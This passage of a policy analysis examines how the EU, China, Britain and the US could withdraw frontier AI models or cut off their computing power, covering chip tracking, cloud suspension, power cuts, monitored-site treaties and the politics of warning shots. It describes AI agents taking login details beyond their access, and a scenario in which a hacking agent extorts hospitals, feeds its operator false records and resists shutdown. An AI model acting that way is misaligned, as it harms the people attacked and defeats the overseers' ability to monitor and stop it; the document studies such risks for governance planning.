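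The Commission's AI Office would normally begin by demanding documents. If the documents did not settle the matter, or if the office suspected a Europe-wide danger, it could test the model after consulting a board of member states. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation with a formal alert. The Commission can also hold talks with the developer and, if the developer offers adequate fixes, make the offer binding and close the case.

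This could easily take months, but the act does not make every step compulsory. The talks are optional, and the Commission can demand a model's withdrawal without testing it first. It must test the model only before demanding that the developer reduce a systemic risk. A company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before a decision, but in an urgent case the Commission can act first and hear the company afterwards. It could therefore demand a withdrawal within days, though officials used to slow product-safety and competition cases might find that hard. Article 93 sets no end date for a withdrawal and no criteria for a model's return.

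The Commission might get an early warning from the developer, though it could come too late if a model is attacking a power grid. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious cybersecurity breaches within five, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of Chinese and Western rules.

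Developers' duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would delay many rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, but not the August 2026 enforcement date for general-purpose models.

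The power to recall models therefore came a few weeks too late for the breach at Hugging Face. It would have been little use anyway, because the AI Act, unlike the FRONTIER Act in the United States, exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible.

Other European authorities can act against products built on a model. In the hospital case, a national regulator could give the contractor at most 15 working days to fix or withdraw its staff management agent, and could provisionally ban the agent if the contractor did not comply. Data protection authorities can move faster, as Italy's did against ChatGPT in 2023, but only if the problem involves personal data.

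### China's emergency system

China handles AI accidents through the system it uses for natural disasters. In February 2025 the government published a national emergency plan that listed "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases for officials to monitor. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are thinking about catastrophes as well as faulty software. China's Emergency Response Law divides the work into prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery. In September 2025 TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, applied the same four phases to generative AI. Its guidance defines ten types of incident and four levels of severity, and advises companies to monitor their services continuously and review how they handled each emergency.

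The guidance is not binding, but some other rules are. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public an AI service that could influence public opinion. Assessors check that the service is reliable, avoids discrimination and upholds "core socialist values". Separate rules in force since November 2025 give most companies four hours to report a serious cyber incident, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, call for closer monitoring of AI risks and stronger security oversight.

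Most of these rules deal with harmful content and ordinary security failures. Zhang and colleagues argue that China has done too little to prevent a catastrophe, and want developers to commit in advance to specific safety measures for models that reach specified dangerous abilities. China therefore has plenty of ways to stop a dangerous model but is weak at spotting one early.

During an emergency, Chinese authorities can ban the use of equipment, close premises and suspend any business activity that might spread the harm. Regulators can also suspend an AI service for serious violations of the 2023 rules. Those rules exempt research that a company has not offered to the public, but the emergency powers have no such exemption. Data centres and commercial internet services need telecommunications licences, which officials can revoke. The state also owns the three big telecoms carriers, which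 are among the country's largest data-centre operators.

Chinese regulators can act quickly. In July 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York, they opened a security review of the company and stopped it from signing up new users. Two days later they ordered app stores to remove its app. Didi could not resume signing up users until January 2023. Regulators can also block new products by withholding approvals. From March to December 2018 they licensed no new video games, though games already on sale stayed available. They could do the same to AI by refusing to register new models.

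The Emergency Response Law requires the authorities to end their measures once the danger is under control. But the government decides when that is, and a Chinese company has little chance of getting a court to overrule it.

### Speed and time limits

China could probably stop a domestic model within hours. Britain could do it within a day or two if ministers were willing to use the Civil Contingencies Act, although they would have to write the rules during the crisis. The EU would probably need at least a week, and longer if the developer resisted.

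Only the British emergency regulations have an expiry date. In the European Union and China, a single authority could restore a model as soon as it was satisfied, without waiting for a legislature or a local government. The model could therefore return quickly, but it might not, because neither the Commission nor the Chinese government would have to explain after a month why it was still unavailable.

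### Models that run abroad

Britain has the least power over frontier models because it depends heavily on foreign companies. Amazon and Microsoft together have 70–80% of its public cloud market, according to figures Onwurah gave MPs. If ministers closed a data centre in London, an American developer could probably serve its British customers from another country within minutes. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that this dependence gives foreign governments a kill switch over Britain. Boost would profit if British customers switched to domestic suppliers, but Britons did lose both Anthropic models because of Washington's June order.

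The EU has more influence because its market is larger and its fines depend on worldwide turnover. A developer would probably still withdraw its model only from Europe, since blocking a region is much easier than checking users' nationality. Strict rules might also keep companies away. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in Britain.

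China is the least exposed to foreign models. Its internet regulator can have foreign AI services blocked if they break the 2023 rules, and OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse Chinese customers. China's own models are harder to contain because Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, and Beijing cannot recall copies already downloaded abroad.

Blocking a model protects a country only from its own residents' use of it. If an agent running in Virginia were attacking hospitals in Manchester, cutting off British customers would not stop it. British ministers could do more by ordering the hospitals to disconnect the affected systems, but that would add to the disruption. To shut down the agent, they would have to ask the US government, which would still need to find a law that let it act.

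## How could computing power be cut off, and how fast?

Even with clear legal power, officials would need somebody to switch off the right machines. They could target deliveries of new chips, the rental of chips in data centres, or machines already running. A cloud provider can cut off a customer in minutes, while stopping deliveries would take months to have much effect. Cutting a data centre's electricity, often imagined as the last resort, might have no effect.

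### Stopping new chips

The United States controls the supply of AI chips mainly through the Commerce Department's export licences. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rules also cover many foreign-made chips, even after they are built into foreign servers.

Policy towards China has swung back and forth. Until January 2026 the department refused licences for certain chips by default. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review. By May 11 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted shipments of the H200, its most advanced chip on the permitted list.

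Congress now wants stricter limits. In early December its leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. A version circulated in November would have made the ban permanent.

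Export controls would not slow the companies that build American frontier models, because chips delivered within the United States don't need an export licence. To stop domestic deliveries, the US government would need a new law or a very broad interpretation of an existing one.

Suppose all chip deliveries stopped anyway, everywhere. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5-fold growth a year implies that the world's installed computing power doubles about every nine months. If deliveries stopped for *m* months and no chips wore out, the stock would be 1 / 2<sup>*m*/9.1</sup> of what it would otherwise have been, which is about 80% after three months and 63% after six. With a slower doubling time of ten months, it would be 66% after six months, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact estimate.

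A six-month stop on chip deliveries would leave every chip already in use running. A developer could also protect its most important training run by taking chips away from customers or smaller experiments. OpenAI splits its computing roughly equally between research and users, so it could reassign many chips this way. The stop would therefore make AI services slower and more expensive, but it might delay the next leading model by much less than six months.

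### Knowing where the chips are

Export licences do little if chips change hands afterwards. America and Singapore have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company, for more than a year over suspected diversion of chips to China. The research group C4ADS linked the company to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had counted every chip, but America's Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November.

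The Chip Security Act, another of the three bills attached to the defence bill, would make the Commerce Department require a tracking or inventory system for advanced chips sent abroad. An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed several acceptable methods, including regular on-site audits, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, and "ping-based location verification".

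To check a chip's location by ping, a trusted server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometres, because the signal had to go there and back. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 45 milliseconds to answer. A smuggler can delay a reply but not speed it up, so the method works if the chip can prove its identity. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have already demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100 chips.

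Nvidia once called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but it now promotes software to its customers that does something similar. On November 30 it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use this software, called Fleet Intelligence. It covers more than 100,000 chips so far, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is far fewer than the 880,000 chips Commerce had approved for China alone.

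Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, can't switch a chip off. According to Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Nvidia deliberately left this ability out to avoid fears of backdoors and remote kill switches. During a shutdown, the software could help officials find machines, but somebody would still have to go and turn them off.

Some researchers have proposed chips that would stop working unless an authority renewed a digital licence every few weeks. Like Japan's reactors, these chips would stop by default, so officials could halt them by doing nothing. The Chip Security Act, as Eastland describes it, would not require such licences. If every new chip needed one and computing power kept growing at its recent rate, licensed chips would provide about 60% of the world's AI computing power after a year and 84% after two. But anyone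 who stole the authority's digital keys might be able to disable much of the world's AI at once, and few foreign governments would want Washington to hold those keys.

### Cutting off rented computers

Rented chips are the easiest to stop because the cloud provider owns the machines and can suspend a customer's account and end every program running under it. Contracts usually let providers do this when the machines a customer rents are attacking others, so in the hospital case a provider might act after one telephone call, without an official order.

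Knowing which account to suspend is harder. Governments increasingly want cloud companies to check who their customers are, as banks have long had to do. A provider can record which company is paying, who owns it and how many chips it is using. It often can't see what the chips are doing, since customers expect privacy and may encrypt their work. Officials could therefore use customer checks to find a known company's machines much faster than they could find an unknown AI agent.

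American law has been slow to cover rented chips. The Commerce Department has not treated cloud computing as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore often rent one abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January by 369 votes to 22, would let Commerce require licences for remote access and punish companies that ignore the requirement. It was still a proposal in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access* (2026). The think tank IAPS supports the bill but argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly. The AI Overwatch Act also has provisions on remote access and may become law first.

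On November 16, before Congress had acted, the Commerce Department issued a rule that uses its existing power over chips to restrict rentals indirectly. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company from China, Russia or another restricted country access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a data centre withholds information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use, as the law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

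The limit is low enough to prevent a large training run. At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure many laws use to define a frontier model. But the limit applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones. A company could apparently rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites, which would be awkward for training a model but adequate for running one.

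The November rule also gives Washington some control over chips already installed abroad. A data centre in Malaysia that begins renting restricted chips to a Chinese company above the limit now needs a licence, even if it bought the chips legally years ago. Data centres that already had such customers get 90 days to obtain one, which is reasonable for an orderly change of customers but far too long in an emergency. Commerce can also tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a risky data centre, using the same kind of letter it sent to Anthropic in June.

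These rules target foreign customers, so they would not help officials cut off OpenAI or an American hospital contractor, but they do force data centres to keep better records. An authority that already knows who is renting a large cluster can write a shutdown order in an afternoon instead of after weeks of enquiries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes restrictions on remote access as a shift from blocking shipments to managing how companies accumulate and use computing power over time.

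The November rule formally abolished the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce had never enforced. This removed a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. If a developer facing a shutdown tried to copy its model to a data centre abroad, officials would now have to stop it by letter or in court.

### What a compute threshold now catches

A government that wanted to stop only frontier work would have to define it. The FRONTIER Act and California's law both set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, and the European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> poses a systemic risk. Reaching 10<sup>26</sup> takes about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days, again at 40% of their top speed. Few organisations have that many chips, so the threshold appealed to lawmakers who wanted to leave universities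 and small companies alone.

A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations no longer picks out the best models. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would not cover those models, however dangerous they turned out to be, and officials could not lower its threshold to include them.

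A threshold that Congress debates for a year may be badly out of date by the time it becomes law. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, used less computing power in its initial training than the model before it, according to Epoch AI estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The nonprofit evaluator METR has since found that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

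Lowering the threshold to the European figure would cover more of the leading models, along with many harmless ones. The AI Kill Switch Act instead sets its threshold in dollars, at $100 million of computing at American cloud rates. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, this buys about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, slightly less than the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so unless officials lower the dollar figure, a developer will be able to use more computing each year without reaching it.

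OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed comparing models by how well they predict unseen text after their initial training. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likes the idea but points out that it misses everything a model learns in later stages. Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because models divide text into pieces in different ways. Direct tests of dangerous abilities, like the government's classified test of hacking skill, seem a better basis for deciding which model to stop, but nobody can run them until the model exists.

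Compute limits would still be useful if applied to a whole company. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though individual models need less of it than outsiders thought. An order halving a developer's total computing power would slow its experiments and training, however large or small its final models were. Cloud providers could easily apply such an order because they would only have to count chips.

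### Six ways to stop a running system

Machines that are already running pose the most urgent problem. Colgan and colleagues arrange the ways of stopping an AI system that is out of control as a ladder of six steps, starting with the most precise:

1. The developer, or the company using the system, notices what it is doing. This step fails if the system hides its activity or nobody is watching carefully.
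2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects the system and cancels its login details. It may have other accounts that no human knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. Copies may be running on machines that the developer doesn't control.
4. The data-centre operator shuts down the building. The operator may refuse, or officials may be unable to reach it.
5. Officials make internet companies cut the building's connections. There may be many of these, and a single missed connection is enough to defeat the order.
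6. A utility or grid operator cuts the power. The building may have its own, or the system may be running abroad as well.

The breach at Hugging Face got past the first step because OpenAI's staff saw an alert and let the test continue. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the agents itself at steps two and three, because they ran on machines it controlled.

Colgan and colleagues are most concerned about a moderately dangerous system that runs on identifiable machines but that its developer can't switch off. In their example, a company licenses a model's weights, adapts the model for commercial hacking work and runs it in a shared data centre. The agent breaks into several hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It also sends the company false records, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

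This example matters because several safeguards fail for the same reason. A capable system that was trying to stay online would attack monitoring, login controls and the developer's off switch, and might also deceive the people who could order a shutdown. An engineer who treated these failures as independent might wrongly think it very unlikely that they would all happen on the same day. No known incident has gone this far, but the agents in the summer's breaches did take a step in this direction by getting hold of login details that nobody had meant to give them.

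### Why cutting the power may not work

A utility can often disconnect a large data centre in seconds by opening a switch at its substation. But Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could currently cut the electricity to a runaway AI system both quickly and lawfully. If the companies involved would not act voluntarily, the government would realistically have to go through the courts.

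Most emergency powers over electricity exist to keep it flowing. On June 30, 2026, during a heatwave, the Energy Department issued an emergency order for the PJM grid, which covers the District of Columbia and all or part of 13 states. The order let the grid operator move data centres and other large users onto their own backup power as a last resort, according to BGR's *Heatwaves Push US To Use Emergency Energy Backups* (2026). It exempted critical services such as air traffic control and water treatment. The government can therefore take data centres off the grid, but this order assumed that their computers would keep running on backup power.

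The energy secretary has a separate power to give grid companies emergency orders when a cyberattack threatens the electricity system, once the president has declared an emergency. This power might cover an agent that was attacking power stations, but it would be much harder to use against one that was locking doctors out of patient records.

Backup power is the main engineering obstacle. When the grid fails, batteries keep a data centre's computers running for a few minutes while diesel generators start. The generators commonly have fuel for a day or two, and lorries can bring more. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power almost simultaneously. They had been using roughly 1,500 megawatts, and grid operators had to deal with the sudden surplus. Colgan and colleagues also cite two recent events in which backup power kept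 data centres running after they lost grid connections.

Some AI sites barely need the grid. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) reports that dozens of temporary gas turbines power the expansion of the Colossus data centre. *This Data Center Is Everything That Everyone Hates About AI* (The New Republic, 2026) reports that the planned Stratos data centre in Utah would have a dedicated gas supply. To cut off a site like this, officials would have to stop the gas, which would involve a different company and different laws from cutting off grid electricity.

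A power cut would also be least effective against an operator that refused to turn off its servers, because that operator would probably start its generators. Officials would have less need to cut power to a cooperative operator, which could turn off its own servers. If an operator refused, the government would do better to get a court order and send marshals and engineers to the building. That might take a day, but they could confirm on site that the machines had stopped.

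Training a model is easier to interrupt than a service for customers. Developers save copies of the model as they train it, so if the power is cut they lose only the work since the last copy. Some training sites may have less backup power for this reason. The saved copies also let a developer resume training as soon as it finds other chips, so a power cut only delays the project.

In a national catastrophe, officials would probably ignore many of these legal problems. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore concentrate on less extreme emergencies. If an incident caused fourteen deaths in sixty hospitals, for example, a utility's lawyers might still want to see a court order before they let anyone cut the power.

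### Who else would lose their computers

How much a shutdown would harm bystanders depends mostly on who uses the building. If officials closed a shared 20-megawatt data centre to stop one copy of a frontier model, more than 99% of the computing they stopped would be unrelated to that model. If they closed a giant site that one AI company uses for training, nearly all of the computing they stopped would belong to that company.

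Two accidents suggest what closing a general-purpose site would do. In September 2025 a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre took more than 600 public computer systems offline, and many were still down weeks later. The following month, a fault in Amazon's cloud services in Virginia disrupted banks, airlines and Britain's tax authority for much of a day. Both were worse than a planned closure would be because nobody had any warning, though an emergency order might not give much warning either.

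Closing a shared building could easily cost more than the incident itself. Parametrix's estimate of losses from the faulty CrowdStrike update works out at an average of about $11 million for each of the 500 largest American companies. If the building housed important systems for ten such companies, and each lost that much, the total would be about $110 million, more than the $100 million in damage that would trigger the AI Kill Switch Act. This is only a rough guide, because some companies would lose nothing and others far more.

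Large banks would probably cope best, since regulators expect them to have a second site that can take over. Hospitals have generators for their operating theatres, but these don't help if the patient records are in someone else's building and that building is closed. Staff would have to go back to paper, cancel appointments and send ambulances elsewhere, much as English hospitals did during WannaCry. If officials closed a building to help sixty hospitals, and it held the records of another ten, seventy hospitals would be in difficulty.

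An order against a model, like one against a building, would hurt government departments. Four frontier AI developers won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025, and in May 2026 the Pentagon made further agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). Officials would be tempted to exempt their own departments. When Commerce began to restore access to Mythos 5 in June, federal agencies were among the first to get it back.

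These costs are a strong argument for making the cutoff as narrow as possible. Suspending one account at a cloud provider affects one customer and the people who rely on it. Officials would cut off the whole building only if they couldn't identify the account or trust the provider's systems.

### Open-weight models

Hugging Face or another host can remove an open-weight model from its website, but people who have already downloaded it can keep running and sharing it. Officials would have to send each operator a separate order, and they would not find most of them.

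Cloud providers could help less with open-weight models than with closed ones, because they often can't tell which model a customer is running. An agent built on open weights could also move more easily by renting another server and downloading a fresh copy of its model, whereas an agent built on a closed model would have to steal the weights first. Colgan and colleagues warn that cutting the power is unlikely to work against a system that can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can find it.

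The supply of chips would still limit the size of an attack. If one copy of a powerful open-weight model needs 32 chips, a thousand copies need 32,000, and very few people could get that many without a cloud provider noticing. Commerce's new limit of about 750 H100s would be enough for 23 copies. Customer checks could make it difficult for a criminal gang to run thousands of copies, though they can't prevent it from running a few. Smaller models need far fewer chips, sometimes only one, so chip controls and customer checks would do little to stop their use.

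A shutdown of only closed models might also leave the public worse defended, because hospitals and banks would lose their best security tools while attackers could still use open models.

### Gathering chips at monitored sites

Some people who want an international halt would deal with these problems by first moving the world's AI chips to places where inspectors could watch them. In November 2025, Scher, Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would require countries to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and keep it at a monitored site. It would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and have inspectors watch those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have suggested a lower limit of eight advanced chips for anyone outside the system.

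The limit of 16 chips is set low to make secret work impractically slow. An undeclared cluster of that size would need about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations. It would also be too small to run one copy of most current frontier models. Declared sites could keep running existing models for the public, so ordinary chatbots could stay available during such a halt.

Monitoring sites in advance would make any later shutdown much faster. Inspectors would already know where the chips were and which companies were using them, and they could confirm within hours that a site had stopped. The tracking systems in the Chip Security Act would help build the register of chips this requires, although Congress intends them for a different purpose.

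Setting up the system would take far longer than any emergency allows. Most AI computing power is already in large data centres, which inspectors could monitor in place. The many small clusters in universities, hospitals and private companies would be harder to deal with, because their owners would have to declare them and then move or sell them. Governments would also have to find chips that smugglers had already hidden. The United States has struggled to find out what happened to the chips that one company bought in Singapore, even with Nvidia's sales records.

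The United States and China would both have to let foreign inspectors into buildings that do military work, or at least accept equipment that measures what the computers there are doing. Neither has shown any sign of agreeing. Even a frightening incident might not change their minds, because each would worry that the other was hiding chips.

Better software would gradually weaken the limits as well. If developers learned to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, 16 chips could do in six months what had previously taken five years. The draft treaty would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training. Inspectors would find it much harder to verify this restriction than to count chips.

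## What decides whether an incident leads to a shutdown?

The US government took Fable 5 offline over a suspected danger, though no disaster had occurred. Halting all frontier work would take much more. People would have to agree that AI had caused serious harm, someone would need to have a suitable order ready, and politicians would have to fear the consequences of inaction more than those of a halt. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but very few want to stop it completely, and President Trump opposes slowing it down.

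### Problems, solutions and politics

The political scientist John Kingdon developed the best-known account of why governments suddenly act on issues they have long ignored. He interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy in the late 1970s, and published his theory in 1984. He argued that problems reach officials through disasters, statistics and complaints. Specialists meanwhile work on solutions, often for years before anybody wants them. Politics changes independently, through events such as an election or a shift in the public mood. Major change becomes possible when a recognised problem, a workable solution and favourable politics coincide, which Kingdon called a policy window. The window closes quickly, so the people who use it are usually those who already had a proposal.

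Politicians may use an incident to push a policy they already wanted, even if it has little to do with the problem. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Iraq. After the attacks of September 11, the United States overthrew an Iraqi government that was largely unrelated to them, because some officials already wanted to do so. A politician who wants to ban superintelligence could use a hospital accident caused by an AI agent in the same way, even if the agent was nowhere near superintelligent.

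Kingdon's account fits the events of 2026 fairly well. In June, officials had a worrying report about Fable 5, a letter ready to send and a company they considered uncooperative. The breach at Hugging Face in July was a worse problem, but they had no suitable order. The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 had also opened a policy window, but governments had no agreed plan for restricting frontier AI, so they took easier steps. Over the following year, Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, and 28 countries signed a non-binding declaration at Bletchley Park.

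The theory explains the past better than it predicts the future, because its supporters can always say the political conditions weren't right when a disaster changes nothing. Forecasters need tests they can apply on the day of the incident.

### What makes a warning shot work

Many people who want to restrict AI expect a warning shot, an event that makes a larger future danger vivid. In 2026, some supporters of an immediate halt proposed a checklist for judging whether a warning shot would work. The event has to be reasonably likely and come while governments can still prevent something worse. It should be vivid and sudden, because people get used to harm that grows slowly. It should also surprise them, or they will treat it as another example of something they already knew. They must blame AI and therefore turn against further development. Finally, a credible response must be available and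 have influential supporters.

An incident is likely to lead to a shutdown only if it creates hostility to further development, but a disaster can instead increase demand for the technology that caused it. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, they might say that a smarter model would have noticed the trick. These arguments would be self-serving but could also be partly right, which would make them hard for officials to dismiss.

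The supporters of the checklist conclude that a warning shot may never lead to an adequate response. They want governments to act now, so they have a reason to discourage waiting, but Covid gives their pessimism some support. The virus may have come from a laboratory, yet the United States took until 2025 to suspend funding for dangerous virus experiments.

An international halt would need more. Past crises suggest that countries reach agreements fastest when five conditions hold:

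- an existing institution can bring them together
- the cause of the harm is clear
- the harm crosses borders
- the main powers' interests point the same way
- a workable solution is available.

The treaty on the ozone layer met all of them. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases could destroy ozone, but manufacturers held off strict controls for a decade. In 1985, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. By then a United Nations agency was already running negotiations, and the largest American producer, DuPont, expected to profit from substitutes. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and it has since removed about 98% of the harmful chemicals. Covid did far more immediate damage, but countries took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. The agreement has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States is not part of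 it.

These conditions are only a rough guide, because they overlap and come from a few famous cases. AI would fit most of them poorly. Harm from an AI agent could easily cross borders, but no trusted international body could investigate it, and the United States and China each want to lead in AI. Frontier AI companies also have no safer product, like DuPont's substitutes, that they could sell instead at a profit.

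### Three incidents compared

Three invented incidents show how the tests work within one country. In the first, an AI agent gets into the control systems of several American power companies in January. Twelve million people lose electricity for four days, and 90 die. Within a week, investigators trace the agent to a leading commercial model and find that nobody had told it to access any power company's systems.

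In the second, a new virus kills two million people worldwide. Intelligence agencies suspect that whoever made it had help from an AI model. Many virologists think it evolved naturally, and no developer can find an incriminating conversation in its records.

In the third, trading agents at several banks, most of them built on the same two models, start selling at the same time. American shares fall 25% in three days and recover only half the loss by the end of the month.

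The table scores each incident from 0 to 2 on how strongly it would push the US government towards halting frontier work at every company. The scores are rough judgements.

| Test | Blackout | Disputed pandemic | Market crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials can still act in time | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Vividness | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Surprise | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blame falls on AI | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Hostility to further development | 1 | 0 | 1 |
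| A halt is ready to use | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 4 | 5 |

The blackout and the crash would be over within days, and officials could then turn their attention to AI. A pandemic might occupy the government for a year or more while AI companies, whose staff can work from home, kept operating.

The blackout and the pandemic would both be vivid because people would die and almost everyone would know somebody affected. Disruption to daily life seems to matter more than how technically impressive an attack is. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it. In 2021 a ransom attack on Colonial Pipeline's office computers led the company to stop pumping fuel to the south-eastern United States, and many Americans still remember the queues for petrol. The market crash scores lower because people would lose savings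 but not heating.

None of the incidents would be a complete surprise. Officials have warned for years about attacks on the grid, although an AI agent attacking it unprompted would be new to most people. Covid has made another pandemic easy to imagine. Share prices crash every decade or so, and investors have blamed computers for the crashes since 1987.

The incidents differ most in how clearly AI could be blamed. In the blackout, investigators have the agent's records, but they would need to publish them quickly because people would probably blame the weather or old equipment first. After a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada in August 2003, officials took three months to publish an interim report, which found that failed alarm software had contributed. Power had been restored long before then. In the pandemic, a doubtful link to AI would probably become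 one more political argument. In the crash, exchanges would know which firms had sold, but economists might disagree for years about whether the agents had started the panic or only sped it up.

Hostility to AI would be strongest after the blackout, but power companies would also want AI to find the remaining weaknesses in their systems. If the agent belonged to a foreign government, people would direct much of their anger at that government. During a pandemic, people would want AI to help design vaccines. After a financial crash, they would direct most of their anger at the banks. The crash might still slow AI more than the blackout would, because frightened investors could stop funding data centres without a government order.

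The blackout is the only incident for which legislators have drafted a response that would stop AI development, in the FRONTIER Act and the Sanders–Casar bill. Neither is law, so the blackout scores 1. The obvious responses to a pandemic are vaccines and limits on laboratories. After a market crash, regulators would adjust their existing trading halts.

Whether AI clearly caused an incident can matter more than how many people died. The pandemic would kill more than 20,000 times as many people as the blackout, but it would be much less likely to lead to a halt, because a government can't easily shut down an industry over harm the industry may not have caused.

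Even the blackout would probably lead only to one model being withdrawn and stricter rules for power companies. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, officials ordered pipeline operators to report hacks and improve their security. An industry-wide halt would become much more likely if a second company's agent caused another blackout a few weeks later. The second Boeing 737 MAX crash made it much harder to blame anything but the plane, and a second blackout would do the same for AI agents.

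### Would rivalry prevent a halt?

A disaster that passed every one of these tests might still fail to stop countries that fear each other. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human mental work. The country that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability *p* the AGI is safe, and the leader gains a prize worth *V*. Otherwise both countries suffer a disaster that costs each of them *D*. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the expected results are:

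Leader: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − *p*)*D*

The disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares them. Leading is better whenever *pV* is greater than *I*, however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose the prize is worth 5, deployment costs 1, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and each country would lose 20 in a disaster. The leader can expect to lose 1 and the follower 4. Each country would therefore rather lead, even though it expects to end up worse off than if AGI had never existed. Tan calls the range of cases where this happens the "suicide region". Suppose a warning shot then convinces both governments that they would each lose 40 in a disaster. The leader can now expect to lose 5 and the follower 8, so leading is still better by 3.

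A warning shot could even speed up the race, because the more a government fears a disaster, the more it wants to keep the technology from rivals it considers careless. If each country thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe but its rival's has only 70%, the advantage of leading is 5 when a disaster does 20 units of harm, and 7 when it does 40.

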